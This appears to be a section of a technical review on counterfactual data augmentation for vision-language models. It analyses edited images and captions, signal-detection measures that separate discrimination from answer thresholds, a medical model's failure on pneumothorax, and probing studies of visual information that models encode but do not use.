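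### Editors that guess the likely context

The argument also needs each edit to change only its intended target, over the full range of possibilities. In *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022) consider edits that change a shortcut but not the label. In their example, a model judges whether a product review is helpful, and the shortcut is how much the reviewer liked the product. To remove the shortcut, an editor rewrites each review as if the reviewer had felt differently about the product, and keeps its helpfulness label.

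Suppose 90% of reviewers are straightforward and 10% are sarcastic. A review with a positive tone could come from a straightforward reviewer who liked the product or a sarcastic one who disliked it. An editor who assumes the reviewer is straightforward, which is more likely, will write a negative version. If the sarcastic reviewer had liked the product, they would have written in a neutral tone, but the editor never produces that version. The model therefore learns to treat positive and negative reviews alike but nothing about neutral ones.

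Mouli and colleagues call such an editor a context-guessing machine. Formally, it takes the input $x$ and fixes the hidden context $Z$ at its most probable value:

$$z^{\text{MAP}}(x) = \arg\max_z P(Z = z \mid X = x)$$

They prove that training on its edits does not, in general, make a model invariant to $Z$. They propose to fix this by sampling from all the likely contexts. The paper has no experiments, so it shows that the gap can exist but not how large it is in practice.

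Inpainting can narrow the data in a similar way, though it doesn't quite fit the definition because it only fills in what might lie behind an object and leaves the rest of the scene alone. A network that produces one plausible fill will probably put plain road under a car whose wheels it has removed, and rarely a jack or a stack of bricks. A model trained on these images may learn to answer "unknown" for a car above bare road but still answer "four" for a car on bricks. Diffusion models can produce several different fills for the same hole, which would help if the trainer used more than one.

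Edits that change the answer, such as giving a car three wheels, are harder still. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* reports that only 110 of 302 candidate counting edits passed its checks. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) had to check that changes stayed inside the intended region, because editors also alter other parts of the picture. These checks reject bad edits, but they may also leave a training set made up only of edits that are easy for the editor to make.

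Some unwanted changes in counterfactual images come from correlations in the original data. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for blond hair trained on celebrity photographs, where blond hair is more common among women. Moving an image directly across this classifier's decision boundary can change the person's apparent gender along with the hair, so the edited pair preserves the shortcut it was meant to break. To avoid this, the paper's method splits the image's internal representation into separate components and changes one at a time.

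Counterfactual edits also improved a classifier that distinguished freight cars from passenger cars partly by the railway tracks. A person first had to mark the tracks as irrelevant, and the edits then changed the tracks but kept the label. Accuracy averaged over the combinations of car and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed about a fifth of the remaining errors. This shows that targeted edits can weaken a known shortcut in an image classifier, though they don't help with shortcuts that nobody has noticed.

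### Wrong captions and harmless rewordings

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CF-VLM*, applied the idea to models that match images with text. For each photograph $I$ and caption $T$, they generated edited images $I'$ and captions $T'$, for example by changing a red apple to a green one. Their training loss has three parts. One is the usual contrastive loss. With $S$ as the matching score and $m_1$ and $m_2$ as fixed margins, the other two are, for a single edit,

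$$L_{\text{scene}} = \max\bigl(0,\; S(I', T') - S(I, T) + m_1\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{edit}} = \max\bigl(0,\; S(I', T) - S(I, T) + m_2\bigr)$$

The second formula teaches the model that a green apple doesn't match "a red apple". The first is odder because the edited image and edited caption match each other, yet the loss pushes their score below that of the original pair. A model could lower both terms by giving a low score to anything that looks edited.

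The table gives accuracy on three benchmarks that test whether a model can reject a slightly wrong caption:

| Model and training | ConMe | ARO | VL-Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ordinary fine-tuning | 54.4% | 71.2% | 74.6% |
| CLIP, CF-VLM | 59.1% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Qwen-VL-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 82.6% | 86.8% | 87.9% |
| Qwen-VL-7B, wrong captions only | 84.1% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| Qwen-VL-7B, CF-VLM | 87.6% | 93.2% | 90.6% |

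The gains are large for CLIP and smaller for Qwen-VL, an early VLM. But the edits doubled the training data, and no baseline used twice as many ordinary pairs. The benchmarks also test the same types of change (to objects, attributes and relations) that the training used. When Zhang and colleagues left one type out of training, CLIP's accuracy on the matching part of ConMe fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points. On POPE, the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning was only 0.5 to 1.2 points.

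A benchmark whose altered captions are all wrong can't distinguish a model that recognises the change in meaning from one that scores any altered caption lower. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested for this difference by adding a rewording that kept the meaning. For a picture of brown grass, the captions were "brown grass", "blue grass" and "chestnut grass". One model trained on wrong captions correctly ranked "brown" above "blue", but put "chestnut" last.

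The rewording is the caption equivalent of a control edit to an image. The table gives results for captions with one replaced word or phrase. "Inconsistent" means the model ranked one correct caption above the wrong caption and the other correct caption below it.

| Model | Original caption beats wrong one | Original and rewording both beat it | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 23.2% |
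| DAC-LLM, an existing model trained on wrong captions | 87.6% | 48.9% | 40.1% |
| New model, wrong captions only | 73.9% | 55.7% | 21.0% |
| New model, wrong captions and rewordings | 69.0% | 58.0% | 16.9% |
| Chance | 50.0% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

DAC-LLM gained 26 points over CLIP on the usual test but only 2 on the stricter one. Kamath and colleagues explain that if every altered caption in training is wrong, a model can achieve a low loss just by detecting alterations. This shortcut is the caption equivalent of learning that "edited means absent" in images.

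The damage depends on how the model is trained. Of seven existing models trained on wrong captions, four were much less consistent than CLIP on replacements, while the other three stayed within four points of it. The new model trained only on wrong captions was slightly more consistent than CLIP. Adding rewordings to the training improved consistency further, but the improvement did not extend to other kinds of rewording. A model trained only on replacements was inconsistent on 26.5% of captions whose phrases had changed places, compared with 21.7% for the original CLIP.

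### Newer tests on models that write answers

CLIP only scores how well a caption fits, so its weaknesses may not carry over to VLMs that write answers. The closest test comes from Chodavarapu (2026), in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, who trained three older open VLMs on 1,996 questions about positions, colours, counts and parts. Each question had a right answer and two slightly wrong ones, such as "left" and "right" for the position of a person. The table gives the change in accuracy on spatial questions from CV-Bench, a separate benchmark, averaged over both orders of the answer options:

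| Training questions | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Idefics2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types | +3.2 | +23.1 | +6.0 |
| Spatial only | +6.9 | +24.3 | +4.9 |
| The other three types | 0.0 | +3.3 | +2.3 |

Most of the gain depended on spatial questions, which fits the warning about unedited cues. But training carried over to new words. When LLaVA-NeXT trained only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right", its accuracy on "above" and "below" rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two-thirds of the gain from training on both pairs. LLaVA-1.5, the only other model in this test, improved by just 2.6 or 3.9 points, depending on which pair its training left out.

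The skill carried over less well to a new format. On true/false statements about positions, the largest improvement was about 3 points. LLaVA-1.5 lost about 3 points when its training included the other types of question, because it answered "true" too often. It also answered "yes" to 62% of the hardest POPE questions, up from 43%, although half of the objects were absent.

It is also unclear whether the wrong answers contributed anything. Chodavarapu trained LLaVA-1.5 on the right answers alone and got 51.3% on the study's own benchmark, compared with 51.5% for the full method and 48.5% for the original model. When the picture was a blank grey image, training raised accuracy from 39.2% to about 45%, so the model partly learned to guess from the text.

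None of these experiments runs the rewording test both before and after training on wrong answers. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that harmless paraphrases changed between 3.3% and 36.8% of current medical VLMs' answers, and that paraphrases reframing presence as absence changed the most answers. This sensitivity to wording may have nothing to do with counterfactual training.

In *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026) directly test counterfactual augmentation with edited images on a recent model, Qwen3.5-4B. They made 2,959 pairs of images in which a local edit changes the correct answer to the same question. They trained the model by distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's probabilities. The teacher was a slowly updated copy of the student that also received a hint about the answer.

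| Training | Both pictures in a pair answered correctly | Average on seven other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.6% | 77.3% |
| Original pictures | 60.6% | 79.8% |
| Original and edited pictures | 59.1% | 79.4% |
| The same, with a loss on the change | 65.8% | 81.0% |

Adding the edited pictures to ordinary distillation gave no benefit. The improvement came from an extra loss that compares how the two models respond to the edit. For each possible next token $y$, it uses the difference

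$$\Delta(y) = \log p(y \mid q, I) - \log p(y \mid q, I')$$

where $I$ and $I'$ are the original and edited pictures and $q$ is the question together with the answer so far. Training makes the student's pattern of differences resemble the teacher's. A language prior that raises "four" equally for both pictures cancels out of $\Delta$, so this term acts only on the response to the image.

The edited pictures may have added little because they were easier. Before training, the model answered 79.5% of them correctly, compared with 62.0% of the originals. Perhaps the editor made the changed detail unusually prominent. Sun and colleagues also asked questions unrelated to the edited region, and the full method did best on these too, so the model had not simply learned to change its answer whenever a picture changed. But the gain over training on the originals was only 1.2 points on the seven other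 benchmarks, compared with 5.2 points on pairs made by the same editor.

### Which changes in the data the edits address

Whether these methods improve out-of-distribution generalisation depends on how the new data differs from the training data. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) sort the differences into changes to the images, questions, answers or combinations of these; questions written to fool a model; and data from other sources. They fine-tuned Google's PaliGemma-3B on VQA v2 without counterfactual examples, so their results show where ordinary training falls short. The model scored 86.3% on VQA v2's held-out questions, 78.9% on rephrased questions and 49.8% on questions written to fool a model. It scored between 22.9% and 48.3% on three datasets from other sources, though these are also harder tasks.

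The reported 86.2% on VQA-CP is weak evidence that the model can handle a change in the usual answers. The model had trained on the ordinary split of the same questions, so the usual answers did not change between its training and test data.

The table applies a similar classification to counterfactual edits:

| What changes in the new data | Do the edits address it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The scene no longer predicts the answer | Yes, if the edits break that link and change nothing else | The toy model of Joshi and He; the railway classifier of Bender and colleagues |
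| A usual answer becomes rare | Only if some edits produce the rarer answers | The counts for wheels above; early methods gained much on VQA-CP v2 and little on GQA-OOD |
| New questions and photographs, with evidence removed in a familiar way | Largely | TIDE's lower mirage rate carried over to MMStar |
| A different editing tool | Partly | Gurram's medical model kept most of its sensitivity with two unfamiliar tools |
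| The answer depends on a cue that nobody edited | Often not | Sentence edits in Joshi and He; mostly spatial gains in Chodavarapu |
| The question or caption has new wording | Not without harmless rewordings in training | The caption tests of Kamath and colleagues |
| Objects look different, or come from a new source | Not directly | *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning holds up only under mild changes in appearance |

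An edited copy keeps the camera, lighting and most of the objects of the original photograph, so a thousand edits of cars photographed in daylight do not show how a wheel looks at night. The same limit applies to medical scans, where a model can respond well to edits of familiar images and still fail on new patients. Covering those cases requires photographs and scans from more places.

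## Whether training improves seeing or only makes models more cautious

After Gurram's training on edited scans, Qwen3.5-4B reported 9.6% of erased lesions as present, down from 42.0%. The model might have learned to detect more in each scan, or to rely more on what it already detected. It might also have become more likely to answer "absent" whatever the scan shows. It would then miss more real lesions too, but the rate of false claims doesn't count those misses.

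### How a stricter threshold imitates better vision

Suppose a model computes a lesion signal for each scan that is weak, medium or strong. It receives 100 scans with the lesion erased and 100 control scans with the lesion intact:

| Signal | Erased scans | Control scans |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 10 |
| Medium | 30 | 30 |
| Strong | 10 | 60 |

The answer threshold is how strong the signal must be before the model reports a lesion. If a medium signal is enough, the model reports 40 of the erased lesions and 90 of the intact ones. If the signal must be strong, it reports 10 and 60. Raising the threshold cuts false claims by three-quarters without changing the signal.

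Signal detection theory separates the threshold from discrimination, which is how well the model tells the two kinds of scan apart. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on when language models should act, gives the standard formulas:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

Here $H$ is the share of intact lesions that the model asserts and $F$ the share of erased ones. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so $z(0.5)$ is 0 and $z(0.9)$ is 1.28. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a higher $c$ means a more cautious threshold. The table adds an invented model with a better signal, and the Evidence Sensitivity Gap (ESG), the extra denials and referrals on erased scans:

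| Model | Erased asserted | Intact asserted | $d'$ | $c$ | ESG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium signal is enough | 40% | 90% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 0.50 |
| Needs a strong signal | 10% | 60% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Has a better signal | 10% | 90% | 2.56 | 0 | 0.80 |

Lowering the threshold for flagging danger can also look like progress. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which tests a VLM on photographs of damaged buildings, notes that if most buildings in a benchmark are unsafe, a model can raise its accuracy by flagging more buildings as unsafe, even if it gets worse at telling safe buildings from unsafe ones.

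Contrastive decoding, which subtracts a model's scores for a noisy copy of an image from its scores for the original, changed how often the model answered "yes" on the object benchmark POPE. The correct answer is "yes" for half of POPE's questions. According to *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, the method raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4% on one part of the benchmark, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On another part, where the model already answered "yes" too often, the share rose from 54.0% to 63.3% and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

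*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* tested a cruder correction on LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding the same constant to the model's preference for "yes" on every question. Although the constant contains no information about any picture, the best value raised accuracy to 86.86%, from 85.49% with ordinary greedy decoding, and beat all three contrastive methods in the study. From the eighth layer onwards, the model's internal activity indicated whether the object asked about was present, but the contrastive correction was almost unrelated to that signal.

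### The abstention ceiling

A developer might hope to fix false claims after training, with a rule that decides when to assert, deny or refer. Gurram proves a limit on such rules. Let $S$ be whatever signals the rule receives, such as the model's confidence or the outputs of several models. Then

$$\text{ESG} \le \text{TV}\bigl(P(S \mid \text{erased}),\, P(S \mid \text{control})\bigr)$$

The right-hand side is the total-variation distance. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. For signals with a limited number of values, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences:

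$$\text{TV}(P, Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_s |P(s) - Q(s)|$$

In the example, the differences are 0.50 for a weak signal, 0 for a medium one and 0.50 for a strong one, so the distance is 0.50. Each rule denies or refers on some set of signals. If the set is "weak", ESG is 0.60 − 0.10, or 0.50. If it is "weak or medium", ESG is 0.90 − 0.40, also 0.50. Denying only on medium signals or denying every time gives an ESG of zero. A rule that chooses among these options at random has an ESG between the lowest and highest of theirs. The proof is essentially that ESG is the difference in probability for one set of signals, and the distance is the largest such difference for any set.

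The ceiling applies to ESG but not to every measure of usefulness. In Gurram's scoring scheme, a correct answer earns 1 point, a false claim about an erased lesion loses 2, and referring an erased or healthy scan to a doctor earns 0.5. Referring a scan with a real lesion loses 0.3. A model that refers every case has an ESG of zero but averages 0.11 points, which is higher than the averages of four of the six open models Gurram tested. A rule can therefore raise this score substantially by referring more often.

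The theorem also assumes that the signals are fixed. Further training can change them, and a second look at the scan can add new ones, so experiments are needed to determine whether either helps.

### Twelve variants and 270 decision rules

Gurram tested twelve changes to the training or the system, most of them additions to the first-stage recipe with erased and control images. The table shows five of these changes, each against its own comparison model. "Unfamiliar tools" are TELEA and Stable Diffusion, and "new sources" are datasets that supplied no training images.

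| Change | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| DPO after the recipe | ESG on the main test, from 0.735 to 0.753 | ESG with unfamiliar tools, from 0.649 to 0.595 |
| Consistency loss | Correct answers about intact lesions with unfamiliar tools, by 3.0 points | False claims on healthy scans, by 5.2 points |
| Gentle training of the vision encoder | Erased lesions asserted, from 11.9% to 6.8% | Correct answers about intact lesions from new sources, from 56.0% to 48.8% |
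| GRPO | Average score on new sources, by 0.124 | False claims on healthy scans from new sources, by 5.4 points |
| Verifier agents, second version | Average score on the main test, to 0.809, the highest of any system | Erased lesions asserted with unfamiliar tools, by 6.1 points |

The consistency loss was the most direct attempt to improve discrimination. Write $s$ for the log-odds of a "present" reply over an "absent" one, and $O$, $C$ and $E$ for the original, control and erased versions of a scan. The main terms that Gurram added to the ordinary loss were

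$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\bigl(1 + e^{\,2 - (s(C) - s(E))}\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(s(O) - s(C)\bigr)^2$$

The first term pushes the control's score above the erased scan's, and the second makes the original and control scores equal. In practice, the model became more likely to answer "present" on all kinds of scan. Gurram attributes this to the second term.

The verifier agents erased the region that a model had marked as a lesion and then repeated the question. They withdrew about 80% of claims after this erasure and kept about 95% after a control edit. But the model rarely drew a box with its false claims, so the verifiers usually had nothing to erase. They also used the same inpainting tool as the main test, LaMa, which probably explains why their advantage disappeared with other tools.

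The worst failure came from training the vision encoder with a higher learning rate. ESG fell to exactly zero on every dataset because the model answered from the question alone, always reporting tumours and masses and always denying polyps.

The 270 decision rules left the trained model unchanged, and 128 of them combined stored outputs from the model, a lesion detector and other checks. Gurram chose rules on one half of the validation cases and tested them on the other. Nineteen rules passed on the first half, but none passed on the second. The best rule raised the average score from 0.539 to 0.706 by reducing how often lesions were reported, both when they had been erased (from 11.2% to 3.9%) and when they were intact (from 77.3% to 72.7%).

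The other 142 rules had new evidence, such as mirrored copies, close-ups and the output of a second VLM. None passed even on the first half. On TELEA edits, they raised the average score from 0.444 to as much as 0.686, but ESG stayed between 0.55 and 0.61, compared with 0.60 for the model alone. The ceiling theorem didn't guarantee this failure, since new evidence can raise the ceiling. The extra evidence apparently added little information beyond the model's first answer.

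Gurram concludes that every apparent gain came from moving the threshold, but the experiments support only the weaker claim that no variant reliably improved discrimination. GRPO raised ESG by 0.083 on new sources, with no interval reported. Discrimination may have improved, or training may have loosened a threshold that was too strict, since ESG is low when a model denies nearly everything. Many variants had only one training run. In a later attempt to adapt the vision encoder, ESG rose by 0.061, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.134, which is consistent with either a worthwhile improvement or none.

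### What training on erased lesions changed

The first stage of training did much more than move the threshold. The rates behind its average ESG, 0.741 with counterfactual images and 0.279 without them, make it possible to estimate $d'$ and $c$, counting correct answers about intact lesions as assertions:

| First-stage training | Erased asserted | Intact answered correctly | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
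| Without counterfactual images | 67.6% | 95.5% | 1.24 | −1.08 |
| With counterfactual images | 13.2% | 87.1% | 2.25 | −0.01 |

Training moved the threshold from very lenient to neutral and nearly doubled discrimination. If only the threshold had moved, far enough to cut false claims to 13.2%, the model would have answered correctly on only 55% of intact lesions. These estimates assume that the signal follows normal curves of equal width, but the comparison with the untrained Qwen3.5-4B does not. The finished model, MedScope-4B, reported fewer erased lesions as present and also answered correctly on more intact ones (84.9% against 75.8%), which a stricter threshold alone can't explain.

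DPO based on lesion removal can also produce most of this gain without fine-tuning on counterfactual images. When Gurram fine-tuned models without those images and then applied DPO, average ESG reached 0.661. DPO therefore greatly improved discrimination in models that had not yet learned from removed lesions, although it did not reliably improve those that had.

To find out whether the model had learned to detect more, Gurram used probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, the vectors it computes between input and answer, to test whether they contain a given piece of information. These probes had to tell scans with the lesion erased from scans with an edited ring around an intact lesion. In the table, the "gap" is how much more often the probe or the model treats the lesion as missing when it has been erased:

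| Measure | Untrained model | After first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's AUC, LaMa edits | 0.870 | 0.901 |
| Probe's AUC, TELEA edits | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Probe's gap, LaMa edits | 0.55–0.57 | 0.64–0.67 |
| Gap in the model's answers, LaMa edits | 0.02 | 0.65 |
| Probe's gap, TELEA edits | 0.47–0.52 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Gap in the model's answers, TELEA edits | 0.13 | 0.64 |

A probe is one possible decision rule, so its gap is a lower bound on the total-variation distance in the ceiling. The untrained model's hidden states would have allowed a gap of at least 0.55 on LaMa edits, but its answers showed almost no gap. After training, the gap in its answers was about as large as a probe could find. The hidden states changed much less than the answers did, and Gurram froze the vision encoder, so its output for a given scan could not have changed. Masking therefore seems to have taught the model mainly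 to use information it already had.

The untrained model's answers depended on the scans more than the table suggests. The gaps in its answers come from only 54 cases, and its ESG on the main test was 0.338. The probes may also have learned to detect something other than the lesion. A probe on the untrained model's hidden states could tell ring-edited scans from originals, with an AUC of 0.62 for LaMa and 0.71 for TELEA, so those states contain traces of editing. Both kinds of scan in the main comparison are edited, but a filled ring and a filled patch differ in shape, and a probe could use that difference.

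Gurram considers perception the main remaining limit. The first-stage model missed 20.1% of the lesions in unedited validation scans. In the finished model, ESG rose from 0.545 for the smallest quarter of lesions to 0.909 for the largest, as expected if small lesions are hard to detect. Other frozen encoders didn't help. On LaMa edits, a probe on Qwen's own encoder reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.81 for BiomedCLIP, a medical model, and 0.71 for RAD-DINO, which specialises in X-rays.

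But a probe's poor performance doesn't prove that information is missing. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* warns that averaging over a whole image can hide details that a probe could recover by first selecting the relevant patches. Gurram's hidden-state probes used either such an average or the last token of the prompt, so they could easily have missed information about a small polyp. Gurram also didn't try retraining the whole encoder.

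### The failure on pneumothorax

If masking had taught the model to rely on the scan in general, the model should also do so for diseases that were rare in training. Gurram tested MedScope-4B on 48 chest X-rays of new patients with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. The model answered "no" to all 48, with a probability close to 1.

Of roughly 7,000 chest X-ray examples in the first stage, 54 asked about pneumothorax. The right answer to 80% of those was "no", and the positive examples came from only four images. The validation set had no positive cases at all, so the rule for choosing the final model could not detect the problem. The table shows how often each version found the pneumothorax in 42 of the X-rays at their original resolution:

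| Model | Pneumothorax found |
|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.5-4B | 12% |
| First stage without counterfactual images | 5% |
| First stage with counterfactual images | 40% |
| Second stage | 40% |
| MedScope-4B (third stage) | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69% |

Counterfactual training at first made the model better at finding pneumothorax, but the last stage, which mixed in ordinary medical questions, undid this. The finished model may still have detected something, since it answered "yes" to "Is there an abnormality?" for 35 of the 42 X-rays with pneumothorax, compared with 28 of 48 without it. How its answers related to the image seems to have depended on which disease the question named.

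Gurram then added 300 patients from the same source, half of them with pneumothorax, to every stage of training. The new model reported pneumothorax in 53 of 100 further patients who had it and in 5 of 100 people who did not. MedScope-4B found none of the 100 cases. The new model is better at distinguishing people with pneumothorax from those without it, because lowering the threshold enough to find half the cases would normally produce many more false alarms. For example, one of the twelve variants, a model with larger adapters, found 25 of the original 48 cases but also reported pneumothorax in 21 of 48 erased versions and 12 of 48 people without it.

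The retrained model's ESG on the main test was 0.740, close to MedScope-4B's 0.758. Its ESG on scans from other medical centres rose from 0.597 to 0.739, but on one set of brain tumours it fell from 0.41 to 0.31. Gurram designed this model after the failure and trained it only once.

Pneumothorax was part of a wider test on 316 cases from new sources. In that test, MedScope-4B made few false claims in large part because it was cautious. It reported only 8.3% of erased lesions as present, compared with 31.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, but it was also correct on only 47.6% of intact lesions, compared with 74.1% for Gemini. Its ESG was slightly lower than Gemini's (0.393 against 0.435).

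### Unused visual information in other models

Other researchers have found that models can have the right information and still answer as if they didn't. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested eight open models on unedited photographs, so the models could not rely on traces of editing. Some of the questions could be answered from the photograph and others could not. On average, the models declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions. When the prompt asked directly whether the question was answerable, they identified 78.0% of the unanswerable ones but also wrongly rejected 22.8% of the answerable ones.

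In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the hidden states during ordinary answering separated questions the model should answer from those it should abstain on with an AUC of 0.90. He and Chen trained the model to write an "answer" or "abstain" token before its reply, after which it chose correctly for 86.3% of questions, up from 56.7%. If the internal signal is normally distributed with equal variance for both kinds of question, an AUC of 0.90 allows about 82% accuracy at the best threshold. Most of the gain could therefore have come from applying a sensible threshold to a signal the model had already computed.

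Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, looked for a similar signal in counting, using pictures such as a three-legged ostrich. When Qwen2.5-VL wrongly gave the usual count, a probe could recover the correct count from the middle layers in 49.8% of cases for the 3-billion-parameter model and 62.5% for the 7-billion one. The remaining errors may be failures of perception, or the probe may have missed the information.

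Fine-tuning the smaller model on pairs of normal and edited pictures raised its accuracy on the edited ones from 11.6% to 65.2%. Zhou and colleagues inserted groups of fine-tuned layers into the original model to locate the change. Replacing only the middle layers brought accuracy to 24.3%, and most of the gain came from later layers. This fits the idea that training changed how the model used the count more than how it extracted the count, although layers from two different models may not work together properly.

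A model can also start using such information without any training. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* put 16 solved examples, with a balanced set of answers, before each question. Accuracy on pictures that contradict the usual answer rose by 27.2 points for the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and 15.1 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. On ordinary pictures, it rose by 2.9 points for the larger model and fell by 1.6 points for the smaller one. Because the models' parameters stayed fixed, the examples must have drawn on abilities they already had.

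Some of this gain may reflect greater caution about the usual answer, since the examples included many unusual pictures. On counting questions, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on unusual pictures and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. But in a second experiment, the researchers used no examples and instead blocked the visual tokens that suggested the usual answer, such as those that identified the animal as a peacock. Accuracy on counting rose by 14.2 points, and blocking the same number of random tokens helped less.

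The examples did not give the models skills they lacked. On plain drawings of 8 to 16 shapes, which have no usual answer to overcome, the examples improved some counts and worsened others. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models gained less than larger ones, so a small model like Gurram's may need training to do what a large one can do with a few examples.

In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave LLaVA-NeXT pictures of odd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, with a sentence to complete, such as "The wolf is howling at the". The model preferred the usual word (here, "moon") for 27% of the pictures. Ortu and colleagues then changed how strongly 40 attention heads, mostly in late layers, drew on the picture and the text. This could raise the share to 74% or lower it to 16%, while changing 100 random heads had little effect. The balance between picture and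 prior can therefore be adjusted late in the model, but the changes pushed the model much further away from the picture than towards it.

*Mirage Probes* raises the possibility that a model's hidden states sometimes represent visual content that isn't there, which would weaken the case that models hold visual information they don't use. If erasing a lesion produced such false content, teaching the model to rely on its hidden states would not help.

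The evidence for false content is indirect. The researchers classed an answer as a mirage if the model gave nearly the same one with and without the image. For paired rewordings of one question, linear probes on the main hidden states identified mirages with 57% to 75% accuracy, depending on the model and benchmark. A classifier that used only the words of the responses reached 45% to 67%. Another type of probe, which compared hidden states with and without the image, reached up to 97%, but the researchers had defined the labels by a similar comparison. The probes worked best on a radiology benchmark where the wording of the questions offers few clues to the answers. The researchers hypothesize from this that models imagine the image there, but they did not alter the supposed false content to see whether the answers changed.

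How much information models encode but don't use also varies by task. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) tested six VLMs on finding matches between images. For exact copies of synthetic squiggles, probes beat the answers of five of the models by 15 to 25 points, even after the researchers corrected for the models' preferences among the answer options. For matching parts of real photographs, the probes were at most 2.6 points better and sometimes worse. Strengthening the probe's signal at a single layer did not change the models' answers.
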